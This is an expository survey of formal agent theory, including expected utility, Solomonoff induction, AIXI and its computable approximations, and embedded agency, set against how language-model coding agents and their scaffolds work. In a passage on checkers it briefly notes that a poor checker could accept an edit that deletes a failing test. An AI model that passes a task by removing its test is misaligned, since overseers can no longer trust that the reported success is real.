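# How close formal models of agents have come to language-model agents

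## What idealized agent models assume and what a language-model agent is

In economics and artificial intelligence, the word "agent" usually means a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. Since the 1940s, mathematicians and economists have worked out how an ideal agent would weigh uncertain outcomes, learn from what it observes and plan ahead. The most complete model of this kind is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed in the early 2000s. AIXI is an idealized agent, a mathematical model that assumes powers no real system has, including unlimited computation.

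The agents that companies now sell have a different origin. A language-model agent is a trained text predictor running in a loop, in which its output triggers actions and the results return as input. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) measures software tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports that the length of task AI systems complete about half the time grew from seconds in 2019 to about sixteen hours in May 2026. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), who include Hutter, concede that the theory of ideal agents had little to do with that progress. How much of the theory still holds for language-model agents is an open question.

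### Expected utility and universal prediction

Suppose an agent has to choose between lotteries, meaning probability distributions over a finite set of outcomes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that four conditions on its preferences turn the choice into arithmetic. In Levine's statement they are completeness (the agent can compare any two lotteries), transitivity (its preferences contain no cycles), continuity (a small change in probability never abruptly reverses a preference) and independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged). If all four hold, there is a function $u$ that assigns each outcome $\omega$ a number, its utility, and the agent weakly prefers lottery $L$ to lottery $M$ exactly when

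$$\sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,u(\omega) \;\geq\; \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)\,u(\omega).$$

Each side is an expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and a middling one has 0.6, the agent prefers the middling outcome to a coin flip between the other two. It would give up the middling outcome for a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary.

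The usual argument for the axioms is that violating them is expensive. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay to trade around this cycle and end up poorer, so competition may eliminate such agents. This argument concerns which agents survive in the long run, so it doesn't establish how closely any particular agent follows the axioms.

The theorem also takes the probabilities for granted, and an agent in an unfamiliar world has to get them from somewhere. Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to predict with every computable hypothesis at once. Write $x_{1:n}$ for the first $n$ symbols of the data and $\mu_1, \mu_2, \ldots$ for the computable probability distributions over such sequences. Solomonoff induction predicts with the mixture

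$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x_{1:n}), \qquad w_i \approx 2^{-K(\mu_i)},$$

where $K(\mu_i)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\mu_i$. (Strictly, the sum runs over a somewhat wider class, whose members' probabilities may add up to less than one.) The number $w_i$ is the hypothesis's prior weight, its share of belief before any data arrive, and each extra bit of program halves it. As data come in, hypotheses that predicted well gain influence over the next prediction at the expense of those that predicted badly. Any predictor that averages hypotheses in this way is a Bayesian mixture.

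The guarantee follows from an inequality near the start of Hutter's analysis in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*. The mixture $\xi$ is a sum of nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as the term for the true distribution $\mu$: $\xi(x_{1:n}) \geq w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$. Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides shows that the mixture's total log loss, the bits of surprise it accumulates over the whole sequence, exceeds that of the true distribution by at most $-\log_2 w_\mu$, or about $K(\mu)$ bits. If the shortest program for $\mu$ is 1,000 bits long, the excess loss is at most about 1,000 bits, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a billion.

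All of this depends on the true environment $\mu$ being among the hypotheses in the agent's mixture, a condition called realizability. Hutter did not consider this a serious constraint because the mixture can include every computable distribution.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins the two pieces. It lives through cycles numbered 1 to $m$. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, the environment returns an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a real number, and the next cycle begins. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole rule for choosing the action in one line:

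$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that represents a complete hypothesis about how the world works, and its weight is $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes every program that outputs exactly the perceptions $o_1r_1..o_mr_m$ when a universal computer $U$ runs it on the actions $a_1..a_m$. This excludes programs that don't reproduce the past perceptions, and AIXI learns only through this elimination. The bracket is the total reward from now to the end of the agent's life. To its left, sums and maximizations alternate in the order of time, as in a chess program's lookahead. Each sum averages over what the environment may return, and each max picks the best action in response.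 The $\arg\max$ at the front selects the first action of the resulting plan. One cycle later, AIXI repeats the entire calculation with one more perception.

Suppose only two programs fit AIXI's history so far, and one is three bits shorter. The shorter program gets eight times the weight, so its probability is 8/9 and the other's is 1/9. Pressing the left button gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Pressing the right button gives 0 under the likelier program and 6 under the other. With one cycle left, AIXI presses left, because a certain 1 is more than the expected 0.67 from pressing right. With two cycles left, it presses right first. If that gives 0, it presses left next for a total of 1, and if it gives 6, it presses right again for a total of 12. The expected total is 20/9, or about 2.2, compared with 2 for pressing left twice. AIXI therefore explores without any bonus for novelty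 and, as Genewein and colleagues note, stops once it is certain enough about the environment.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by this prior, though another agent may well do better in a given environment. The weighting depends on the choice of $U$, since a program that is short for one computer can be long for another. The difference in length is at most a fixed constant, the length of a translator between the two machines, but Genewein and colleagues grant that in practice it may be more than a nuisance. Nobody can run the equation, because AIXI is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody can tell when it has settled. Hutter describes AIXI as more a definition than an algorithm, and researchers have since built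 computable versions.

Another assumption is that the agent is separate from its environment. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, models the two as machines, each with a work tape that the other cannot read. They interact only through the actions the agent writes and the perceptions and rewards the environment writes back. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call such agents dualistic. Their example is Alexei, who plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold every possible game in his head, and he is not part of any of them.

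Emmy, their other character, plays real life. She is an embedded agent, part of the environment she reasons about. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her. She cannot store even one complete and accurate model of a world that includes her, so the truth is not among her hypotheses. Realizability therefore fails, and a number of guarantees that depend on it no longer hold. AIXI would have the same problem in her place. Meulemans and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, point out that its hypotheses cover only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI is not itself computable even in that weak sense. This constraint, which Hutter thought mild, excludes the true environment once the world contains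 the agent's equal, such as a second AIXI.

### A language-model agent at work

A language model is a neural network, and nearly all current ones are transformers. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it assigns high probability to the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a large body of text. Levine writes the objective as the average of $-\log s(x)$, where $s$ is the model's distribution over texts $x$ that people wrote. This is log loss, the same quantity as in Solomonoff's guarantee, which is the main reason to look for a link between language models and Solomonoff induction.

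Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. They also use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and code. The model makes attempts, a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The score is a reward in the formal sense, but training uses it to change the weights, and the deployed model runs without it. Levine warns against assuming that the model has adopted the training reward as its own utility function. Often it has not, especially when the situations in which it is used differ from those in training.

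A language model's weights usually stay fixed during use. The model works from the text in its context window, the limited stretch of tokens it can process at one time. It can still adapt to that text, an ability called in-context learning. For example, given three dates in an odd format, it will write the fourth the same way.

A model alone produces an answer and stops, so it is not yet an agent, as *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) points out. The rest of the agent is the scaffold, which many recent authors call a harness. It is the ordinary program around the model that builds its prompts, runs its tools and stores its memory. In the account given by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), the model reasons over the text it receives and proposes the next step, and the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do and what persists. According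 to *Inference after coding agents* (2026), most current writers reserve the word "agent" for systems in which the model's output determines which actions to take and in what order. If a programmer has fixed the sequence of model calls in advance, they call the system a workflow.

Suppose someone types "Fix the failing test" into a language-model agent. The project's calendar code treats 2000 as an ordinary year, but the test expects a leap year.

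1. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (read a file, edit a file, run a command) and the user's request.
2. It sends the prompt to the model, which generates text token by token. The text contains a tool call, an action in a prescribed format, in this case a command to run the tests.
3. The scaffold executes the command and appends the output to the context, including the error message with the name of the failing test.
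4. It calls the model again on the longer text. This time the tool call requests the calendar file, and the scaffold adds the file's contents.
5. The next call yields an edit that puts in the missing rule for years divisible by 400, and the one after that runs the tests again. They pass.
6. The model writes a short summary with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Anthropic's documentation describes the same stopping rule for the loop behind its coding agent, Claude Code. It says a quick question might take two or three passes through the loop, while a complex task can chain dozens of tool calls over many passes. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes two complications of longer jobs as part of the mainstream design. When the accumulated text passes a threshold, the scaffold compacts it before the next call. The model can also start sub-agents, which are further model loops with their own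 tasks. Some scaffolds can run sub-agents at the same time, and others only in sequence (*SkVM*, 2026).

The session resembles Hutter's cycle, with tool calls as actions, their results as observations, and the context as the history. Hutter's general definition of an agent requires only that each action depend on the history so far. The session roughly satisfies this until the scaffold compacts the context, after which actions depend on a shortened version. But no step lists candidate worlds or averages reward over their futures, as the one-line equation does, and no reward $r_k$ arrives. The message that the tests passed was another observation, a line of text.

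A language model could still implement the missing parts implicitly, through computation learned in training. Genewein and colleagues think a strong enough predictor with explicit planning on top would follow AIXI's recipe. They consider it an open question whether today's scaffolds supply that planning, or whether reinforcement learning has taught the models to do something equivalent internally.

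### When an idealization can be removed

The fact that AIXI is false of every real agent is not by itself an objection to it. Physicists assume frictionless ice in their calculations, and economists assume omniscient buyers. McMullin (1985) named this practice in *Galilean Idealization*. The modeller deliberately distorts a situation to make it tractable, then gradually adds the complications back. This second step, de-idealization, replaces an unrealistic assumption with a more realistic one while preserving the useful results. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, distinguished Galilean idealization, which requires de-idealization, from minimalist idealization, which keeps only the core causes of a phenomenon and needs no later correction. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, report the philosopher Robert Batterman's complaint that there is something paradoxical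 about justifying a distortion by the prospect of removing it.

Replacing an idealization with a more realistic assumption sometimes works. Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom treated the electron with Newtonian mechanics, although the electron moves fast enough for relativity to matter. A few years later, Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity. His version predicted the fine structure of hydrogen's spectrum, which Bohr's had missed, and it reduces to Bohr's model when the electron is slow. Both models still treated the proton as a structureless point. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, use this case to argue that partial repairs are enough to justify trusting a model within some range of conditions, without first recovering the full truth about the atom.

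The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives a condition, due to the philosopher Ronald Laymon, for conclusions about an ideal system to carry over to a real one: the closer the real system comes to the ideal, the closer its behaviour must come to the ideal behaviour. If behaviour changes abruptly when the ideal is reached, we may learn little from results about the ideal about any system that falls short of it.

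The assumption of unlimited computation looks removable, at least in principle. Genewein and colleagues mention algorithms that approximate AIXI from below and provably improve with more computing time, though these are impractical and are not language models. The assumption that the agent is separate from its environment looks harder to remove. It can't be relaxed gradually, because an agent with twice the memory is still part of the world. Removing it also changes the rest of the model, since a world that contains AIXI is no longer among AIXI's hypotheses. Knuuttila and Morgan found the same pattern in economics, where restoring an omitted factor tends to change what was already in the model.

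### Six assumptions and three tests

Six assumptions of the ideal model matter most for language-model agents, and these agents depart from every one of them.

1. *Unlimited computation.* A language-model agent spends a bounded amount of computation on each token and has to finish within a budget of tokens, time and money.
2. *Realizability.* Nothing ensures that the code bases, websites and people it meets match any hypothesis its training could have produced.
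3. *An agent separate from its environment.* A coding agent's notes, its settings and sometimes the code of its own scaffold are files on the computer it works on, where it can read and change them.
4. *A given reward or utility.* It gets a request in words, and no number tells it how well it is doing.
5. *Exact Bayesian learning.* Its weights stay fixed while it works, and it adapts to the text in its context by whatever procedure training happened to produce.
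6. *A single decision-maker that plans optimally.* Its behaviour comes from many separate model calls, sometimes by several sub-agents or different models, and none of them searches the full tree of possible futures.

Relaxing one of these assumptions makes a theory more realistic, but it may still not describe any agent that people actually run. A bridging result is a theorem that connects formal models to language-model agents. Its definition of an agent must cover language-model agents, someone must be able to check its assumptions on one, and its conclusion must concern what the agent will do.

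AIXI's optimality theorem covers only the policy that its equation defines, so it does not apply to language-model agents. Hutter's general definition of an agent covers nearly everything, so it yields no predictions. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is more useful because it applies to anything with preferences over lotteries, and a tester can give a language-model agent thousands of choices and look for cycles in its preferences. But the axioms range over infinitely many lotteries, so a finite set of choices can refute them but cannot establish them. Even where the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that some utility function exists. To predict the agent's next choice, someone must first measure that function on other choices and confirm that it stays the same across prompts.

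## Computable versions of AIXI compared with language-model agents

AIXI's optimality theorem would matter more for real agents if it held, at least roughly, for a program that people can run. Researchers have built several runnable approximations of AIXI, each of which gives up a different part of the ideal.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

No program can choose AIXI's actions exactly. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove this by contradiction. Suppose a program did compute those actions. Then there is a computable environment that runs the same program, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what the program would do, and gives 1 in every cycle after the agent first deviates. Because this environment is computable, it is among AIXI's hypotheses with some prior weight $w$. In this environment, AIXI acts as the program does, receives 0 in every cycle and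 learns to expect more zeros, until the average reward it expects falls below $w$. But its history is still consistent with the hypothesis that deviating would give 1 in every later cycle, so the expected average reward from deviating is at least $w$. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

For every deterministic agent program, including a language-model agent with a fixed random seed, there is a similar environment that gives that agent no reward and almost any other agent a high reward. So no agent that runs on a computer can be optimal across all computable environments.

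Hutter had taken AIXI to be limit-computable, but he and Leike found that ties between actions can prevent this. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program may keep changing which one it ranks higher forever, even as its estimates improve. An agent that accepts any action within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem, and it is limit-computable if its lifetime is fixed.

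With an infinite future, the definition of value has to change as well. The original one counts only rewards in futures that never end. Offered a reward of 1 after which the world stops, or a tiny reward followed by an eternity of nothing, an agent that uses this definition takes the tiny reward. Leike and Hutter's recursive definition counts every reward received, and it makes the $\varepsilon$-optimal agent limit-computable again. (Their abstract states flatly that AIXI is not limit-computable. The proof covers the original infinite-future version on certain universal machines, and for exact AIXI with a fixed lifetime their bounds leave the question open.)

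Limit-computability is the loosest standard under which an ordinary computer can still approach the answer, and Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must meet it to be useful for guiding practical research. Their results also show that the difficulty comes from learning. If the agent already knows its environment, and that environment is computable and never ends, a program can compute near-optimal actions, however slowly. A practical version of AIXI therefore has to replace the universal mixture and then make planning computationally feasible.

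### AIXItl: a search over all short programs

Hutter first considered an agent that keeps only hypotheses of limited length and running time and plans over them by brute force. With vastly more time per move, this agent would beat any brute-force chess player, but brute-force players are very poor at chess. His computable version of AIXI, AIXItl, instead searches over all agent programs that are at most $l$ bits long and take at most $t$ steps per cycle, whatever method they use to choose actions.

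Hutter has each candidate output an estimate of its own future reward along with its action, so that the candidates can be compared. A candidate could be chosen because it overestimates its reward, so AIXItl first screens them. It checks every string of $l_P$ bits as a possible mathematical proof and keeps only the candidates whose estimates are proved never to exceed the expected reward under AIXI's mixture. In each cycle, it then runs every remaining candidate for $t$ steps and takes the action with the highest estimate.

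Hutter proved that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any candidate within the three limits. The theorem compares provable estimates, not rewards. Hutter acknowledges that a program may act well without being able to justify its actions in this form, and AIXItl is not guaranteed to match it. A language-model agent is such a program. Its developers could attach a constant estimate of 0, which cannot be too high if rewards are never negative, but the theorem would then show only that AIXItl's estimate is at least 0.

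AIXItl's computation time is of order $t \cdot 2^l$ per cycle, after a set-up of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$ that typically takes far longer. For programs of up to $l = 100$ bits, which is less than thirteen characters of text, the factor $2^l$ is about $10^{30}$. A machine that finished $10^{18}$ candidate runs every second would need about 40,000 years to choose one action. A language model with a billion 16-bit weights is 16 billion bits long. Hutter expected that AIXItl could be implemented directly, at best, for toy environments.

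### MC-AIXI-CTW: a small mixture and a sampled plan

The first version to learn and play actual games was no longer universal. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) replaced the learning half of the AIXI equation with context-tree weighting and the planning half with Monte Carlo tree search, both of which could run on an ordinary workstation. The agent is usually called MC-AIXI-CTW, after these two algorithms.

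Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which treat the history as a string of bits. To predict the next bit, a tree reads backward from the most recent bit until it reaches a context stored in the tree, then uses the probability stored there. One tree may use only the last bit, while another uses the last three if the last was a 0. The stored probability comes from counting the bits that have followed that context. After $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is $(b+\tfrac12)/(a+b+1)$, so eight ones and one zero give 85%.

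Nobody knows in advance which tree is right, so context-tree weighting averages all of them up to a maximum depth $D$, and gives more prior weight to smaller trees. Adding up the trees one by one would take on the order of $2^{2^D}$ steps. The algorithm avoids this with a recursion. For each context $n$ it computes

$$P_n = \tfrac12\,P^{\mathrm{count}}_n + \tfrac12\,P_{0n}\,P_{1n},$$

where $P^{\mathrm{count}}_n$ is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits that have followed $n$, and $0n$ and $1n$ are the two contexts that extend one bit further back. The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that look further. At depth $D$ only the counting term remains. The value for the empty context is the exact Bayesian mixture over all the trees, and each new bit changes only about $D$ of the numbers.

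For planning, the agent samples possible futures from this mixture. It keeps a tree of the futures it has sampled, and at each simulated choice after history $h$ it takes the action $a$ with the largest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took $a$, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the horizon (the number of cycles the agent looks ahead), and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the lowest and highest possible rewards in one cycle. The first term is larger for actions that have done well, the second is larger for actions the search has rarely tried, and $C$ sets the balance between them. When a simulation leaves the stored tree, it continues with random actions up to the horizon. With unlimited simulations, the estimates converge to the values obtained by alternating averages and maximizations,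 as in AIXI's equation, up to that horizon.

With a long enough life and full planning, the agent is also guaranteed an average reward that approaches the best possible in some environments. In these environments, the next perception depends only on the last few cycles, the rule never changes, and no mistake is permanent. Veness and colleagues admit that the argument is not completely rigorous, because it covers a countable set of models and the agent's set is uncountable. The guarantee also assumes realizability, as Hutter's does, but for a much narrower class of environments.

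"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests its agent on nine small problems without giving it the rules. The agent first learns while acting mostly at random. The random actions are then switched off, and its average reward is measured over 5,000 cycles. For comparison, the paper replaces the agent's tree search with a one-step planner, which tries each first action, continues at random and averages the results.

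| Problem | Horizon (cycles) | Cycles of experience | Seconds per action | Reward per cycle, tree search | Reward per cycle, one-step planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 10 | 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4×4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
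| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three-card poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All eight tree-search scores are optimal or close to it, and the agent matched or beat two earlier learning algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Tree search made a large difference only in the extended tiger problem, where a tiger is behind one door and gold behind the other. The agent can hear the tiger only while sitting down but must stand up to open a door, so it needs a plan of several steps. Veness and colleagues think that the other problems were too simple to need much planning and that an accurate model mattered more.

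The ninth problem was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the agent perceives only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with nothing in sight. One cycle of this game takes 26 bits to record and the trees used only about the last 96 bits, so the agent remembered fewer than four cycles. It also planned only four cycles ahead. Planning over a short horizon leaves out any benefit of exploring that comes later. Unlike AIXI, this agent needed a schedule of random actions to make it explore.

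Seventeen years after the first version of that paper, Genewein and colleagues still cite the agent as their example of progress towards practical algorithms, and write that deriving algorithms that scale "remains elusive". The later advances they mention are theoretical. They say that Catt and colleagues (2023) and Kim and Lee (2026) showed that most of AIXI's work could in principle move from the planner to the predictor.

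### Learning as a way to shorten the search

AIXItl's computing time includes the factor $2^l$ because nothing indicates in advance which program will work. Earlier, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a universal solver with the same factor, for problems whose solutions a program can check. It takes at most about $2^{\ell(A)}$ times as long as any specialized solver $A$, where $\ell(A)$ is the length of $A$ in bits. Solomonoff later observed that experience can reduce this factor, because a solver built from familiar parts has a shorter description. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) extends this idea to language models that reason in text before answering.

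Achille and Soatto define how long a random process takes to solve a task. A run that depends on a lucky guess can be short but unlikely, so they divide the length $T(h)$ of a successful run $h$ by its probability $\nu(h)$, and call the smallest ratio the proper time. If the best chain of reasoning has 1,000 tokens and the model produces it with probability $2^{-20}$, the proper time is about a billion tokens. A tree search that always extends the partial chain with the lowest ratio of length to probability will find a solution within about twice the proper time. Sampling chains to the end has no such guarantee, because a few endless ones can make the expected time infinite. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model is not an optimal solver on its own but becomes one when combined with a suitable search procedure.

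Their central theorem, "information is speed", says how much data $D$ can help:

$$\log_2 \frac{\tau(h)}{\tau(h\mid D)} = \log_2 \nu(h\mid D) - \log_2 \nu(h),$$

where $\tau$ is the proper time of the successful run. If training raises the probability of the 1,000-token chain from $2^{-20}$ to $2^{-10}$, the search becomes 1,024 times faster. As they note, this follows from the definition of proper time by simple algebra. It holds for any model, but it doesn't establish that training will raise the probability of the right chain.

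Two further results depend on more. One caps the logarithm of the speed-up at $K(q)$, the length of the shortest program for the process $q$ that generated both the training data and the new task. The derivation uses an ideal compressor as the starting point. A real network can gain more than $K(q)$ bits simply because it starts out worse, as when an untrained one learns a trivial pattern. The other result predicts how the speed-up grows with the number of training tokens $n$:

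$$\log_2 \text{speed-up} \approx T(h)^{\beta} - \beta\,\frac{T(h)}{n^{1-\beta}}.$$

Achille and Soatto assume a generalized form of Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity in which the information shared by two long stretches of text grows as a power $\beta$ of their length. With $\beta \approx 0.8$ for natural language, reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens would require about 100,000 training tokens. They consider this figure realistic for fine-tuning but clearly too low for training from scratch.

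The theory also implies that an agent with unlimited computation has no reason to learn, since it can try every answer until the checker accepts one. The paper calls this the savant regime and recommends penalizing time during training. All of this assumes that a reliable checker exists. The failing calendar test would count as one, but a poorly designed checker might also accept an edit that deletes the test.

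Of the computable results so far, this one comes closest to connecting formal models of agents with language-model agents. Its definition explicitly covers language models, treating the model's stored activations as the state of the process, and anyone with access to a model can compute the probability it gives to a known solution. But the time bound holds for an agent that runs the prescribed search. An ordinary coding agent follows one line of work and appends each result to its context, so the bound doesn't limit how long it will take.

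### A part-by-part comparison

MC-AIXI-CTW makes a good point of comparison because all its parts are explicit.

| Part | MC-AIXI-CTW | Language-model agent | Is there a counterpart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis class | All suffix trees up to a fixed depth, with known prior weights | No stated class; whatever the network can represent and training favours | Only implicit |
| How it gets its predictor | Exact Bayesian updating, starting from empty counts in each environment | Gradient training on text and then on tasks, before use | Yes, by a different route |
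| Planning | Hundreds or thousands of sampled futures per action | Reasoning in text; no separate search in the ordinary loop | Only implicit |
| Horizon | Fixed at 2 to 12 cycles | None set; the loop runs until the model stops calling tools or a budget runs out | None |
| Source of reward | A number from the environment in every cycle | None during use; a request in words | None |
| Learning during use | Updates its counts after every perception and keeps them | In-context learning with fixed weights; notes, if the scaffold saves them | Partial |

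The two kinds of agent are most alike in their predictors. Both predict what comes next from a record of actions and results, and both can assign a probability to each possible continuation. The language model has a vastly longer memory, and its predictions cover far more of the world. We can calculate the prior weight that MC-AIXI-CTW gives to a particular tree and how far the evidence has raised or lowered it, but nobody can extract such weights from a transformer. This is so even though ideal training on log loss provably produces a predictor equivalent to a Bayesian mixture.

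The two kinds of agent differ most clearly in how they handle reward. MC-AIXI-CTW predicts its next reward in the same way as its next observation, so its planner always has predicted rewards to add up. A language-model agent that finds two ways to fix a bug has no scores for them unless its developers provide a source, such as a test suite or a second model that grades drafts.

The comparison is also between an untrained agent and a trained one. MC-AIXI-CTW needed half a million cycles to learn tic-tac-toe because it started with no knowledge of the game, whereas a language model has learned the rules during training, before its user opens a session. Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a learning algorithm, it corresponds to a network architecture together with its training procedure. A trained model should therefore be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same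 training data. They grant that a transformer might beat even that version on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is certain only as the range of tasks widens towards all computable ones.

### The predictor-plus-planner recipe

Genewein and colleagues propose adding explicit planning to a strong predictor, which would close some of the gaps in the table. They argue that pretraining on a huge and varied text corpus approximates universal compression with bounded resources, and that the approximation improves with scale. If the predictor can do most of what AIXI does, as the later theory suggests, then a large pretrained model already supplies the harder part. The agent would still need planning, which would include search while it is in use. They take this as some support for the conjecture that current methods can go quite far towards general intelligence.

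MC-AIXI-CTW is a small working agent that combines a predictor with a planner, and its results partly support the argument that a good predictor needs only a simple planner. Its crude planner was usually enough, and more search fixed the problem where it wasn't. But its predictor was an exact mixture over a class of models suited to the test problems. A planner that relies on a language model inherits the model's errors, and it may favor actions whose results the model overestimates.

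Genewein and colleagues call the arguments for their proposal "neither complete nor conclusive", and they list continual learning, tasks with very long contexts and robust planning as clear weaknesses of today's models. They also grant that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems meant to be useful in the real world. Narrowing the set of worlds would require strong extra assumptions. They suggest that a milder remedy may be to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible. The data would then determine which worlds count as simple.

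The recipe does not specify what the planner should maximize. Internet text contains no reward signal for the agent's current task, and a better predictor of that text would not add one. If the agent has only a request in words, someone still has to turn that request into a score the planner can maximize.

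## Formal agents that are part of their environment or have no given reward

The runnable versions of AIXI do not need unlimited computation, but they still assume that the agent is separate from its environment and receives a reward from it in every cycle. Two lines of research have tried to remove these assumptions. One keeps most of AIXI's mathematics and changes what the agent predicts or what it maximizes. The other starts from a reasoner that has too little time to work out everything its beliefs imply.

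### AIXI as a predictor of its own actions

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts (observations with their rewards) but not the agent's own actions. The most direct way to model the agent as part of its environment is to treat the whole record of alternating actions and percepts as the output of one unknown program and apply Solomonoff induction to it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but nobody had proved it.

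Joint AIXI plans as AIXI does, except that it treats its own actions as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9, and every button gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1, and every button gives a reward of 0. The choice of button makes no difference under either hypothesis, so ordinary AIXI values both buttons at 0.5. Joint AIXI values left at 0.9 and right at 0.1, because pressing left would be evidence for the first hypothesis. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory. Under the rival theory, causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause.

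Learning is the harder problem. As with AIXI, no program in Joint AIXI's mixture can compute the agent's actions, so realizability fails. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they considered the worst case, in which an adversary picks them.

In the worst case, joint AIXI's predictor fails even in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. A 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane implies that for some action sequences, the probability Solomonoff's mixture gives to the copied bit falls short of 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often, so the probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. AIXI's own mixture includes the copying environment, so it has the usual bound on total excess loss, which joint AIXI lacks.

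The failure depends on the probabilities for the next bit adding up to less than one, which can happen because some programs in the mixture print a few symbols and then nothing more. Dividing each probability by their sum corrects this and reverses the result. The corrected mixture's probability for a bit then converges to 1 wherever a computable rule fixes that bit from the bits before it, no matter who picks the other bits. Joint AIXI's predictor therefore learns every deterministic environment in its class. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI, choosing its own actions, would ever produce one of the harmful sequences.

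Both theorems concern selected bits, the positions in a sequence that follow a rule when the rest may not. An image classifier faces the same problem, since it has to predict the labels and not the images. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, asked how fast the learning goes. If a $k$-bit program generates the entire sequence, the mixture's errors over all time add up to at most about $0.69k$. If only every second bit follows a rule, each error still tends to zero, but the sum can be infinite. It grows slowly, at most a little faster than $\log^2 N$ after $N$ bits. Their bound also contains a factor of $2^k$, where $k$ is now the length of the rule's program, so ten more bits in the rule raise the bound about a thousandfold. They don't know whether that factor is necessary. (Their paper also supplies a proof for most of the earlier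 convergence theorem, which had relied on a private communication.)

In their example, someone who has seen nothing but sunrises becomes sure that the sun will rise forever. A second person, who sees the same sunrises but also receives a stream of bits from a black box, may grow ever more confident that the sun will rise tomorrow and still expect it to fail to rise on some later day. Only uncomputable streams have this effect, and a computable random process has zero probability of producing a stream that does. If the predictor takes the extra bits as inputs and doesn't try to predict them, as AIXI does with its actions, the problem disappears and the total error stays below a constant. Separating the agent from its environment is unrealistic, but it gives AIXI a stronger learning guarantee than joint AIXI has.

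### Agents that predict themselves and each other

Adding an agent to its own hypotheses may not restore realizability, because the addition can change the agent's policy. If two agents are learning about each other and the first has no hypothesis that matches the second's policy, adding one changes the first agent's beliefs and therefore its policy. The second agent's hypotheses may now lack this new policy, and adding it changes the second agent in turn. The regress stops only if the class of hypotheses already contains the best policies of agents that reason with the same class.

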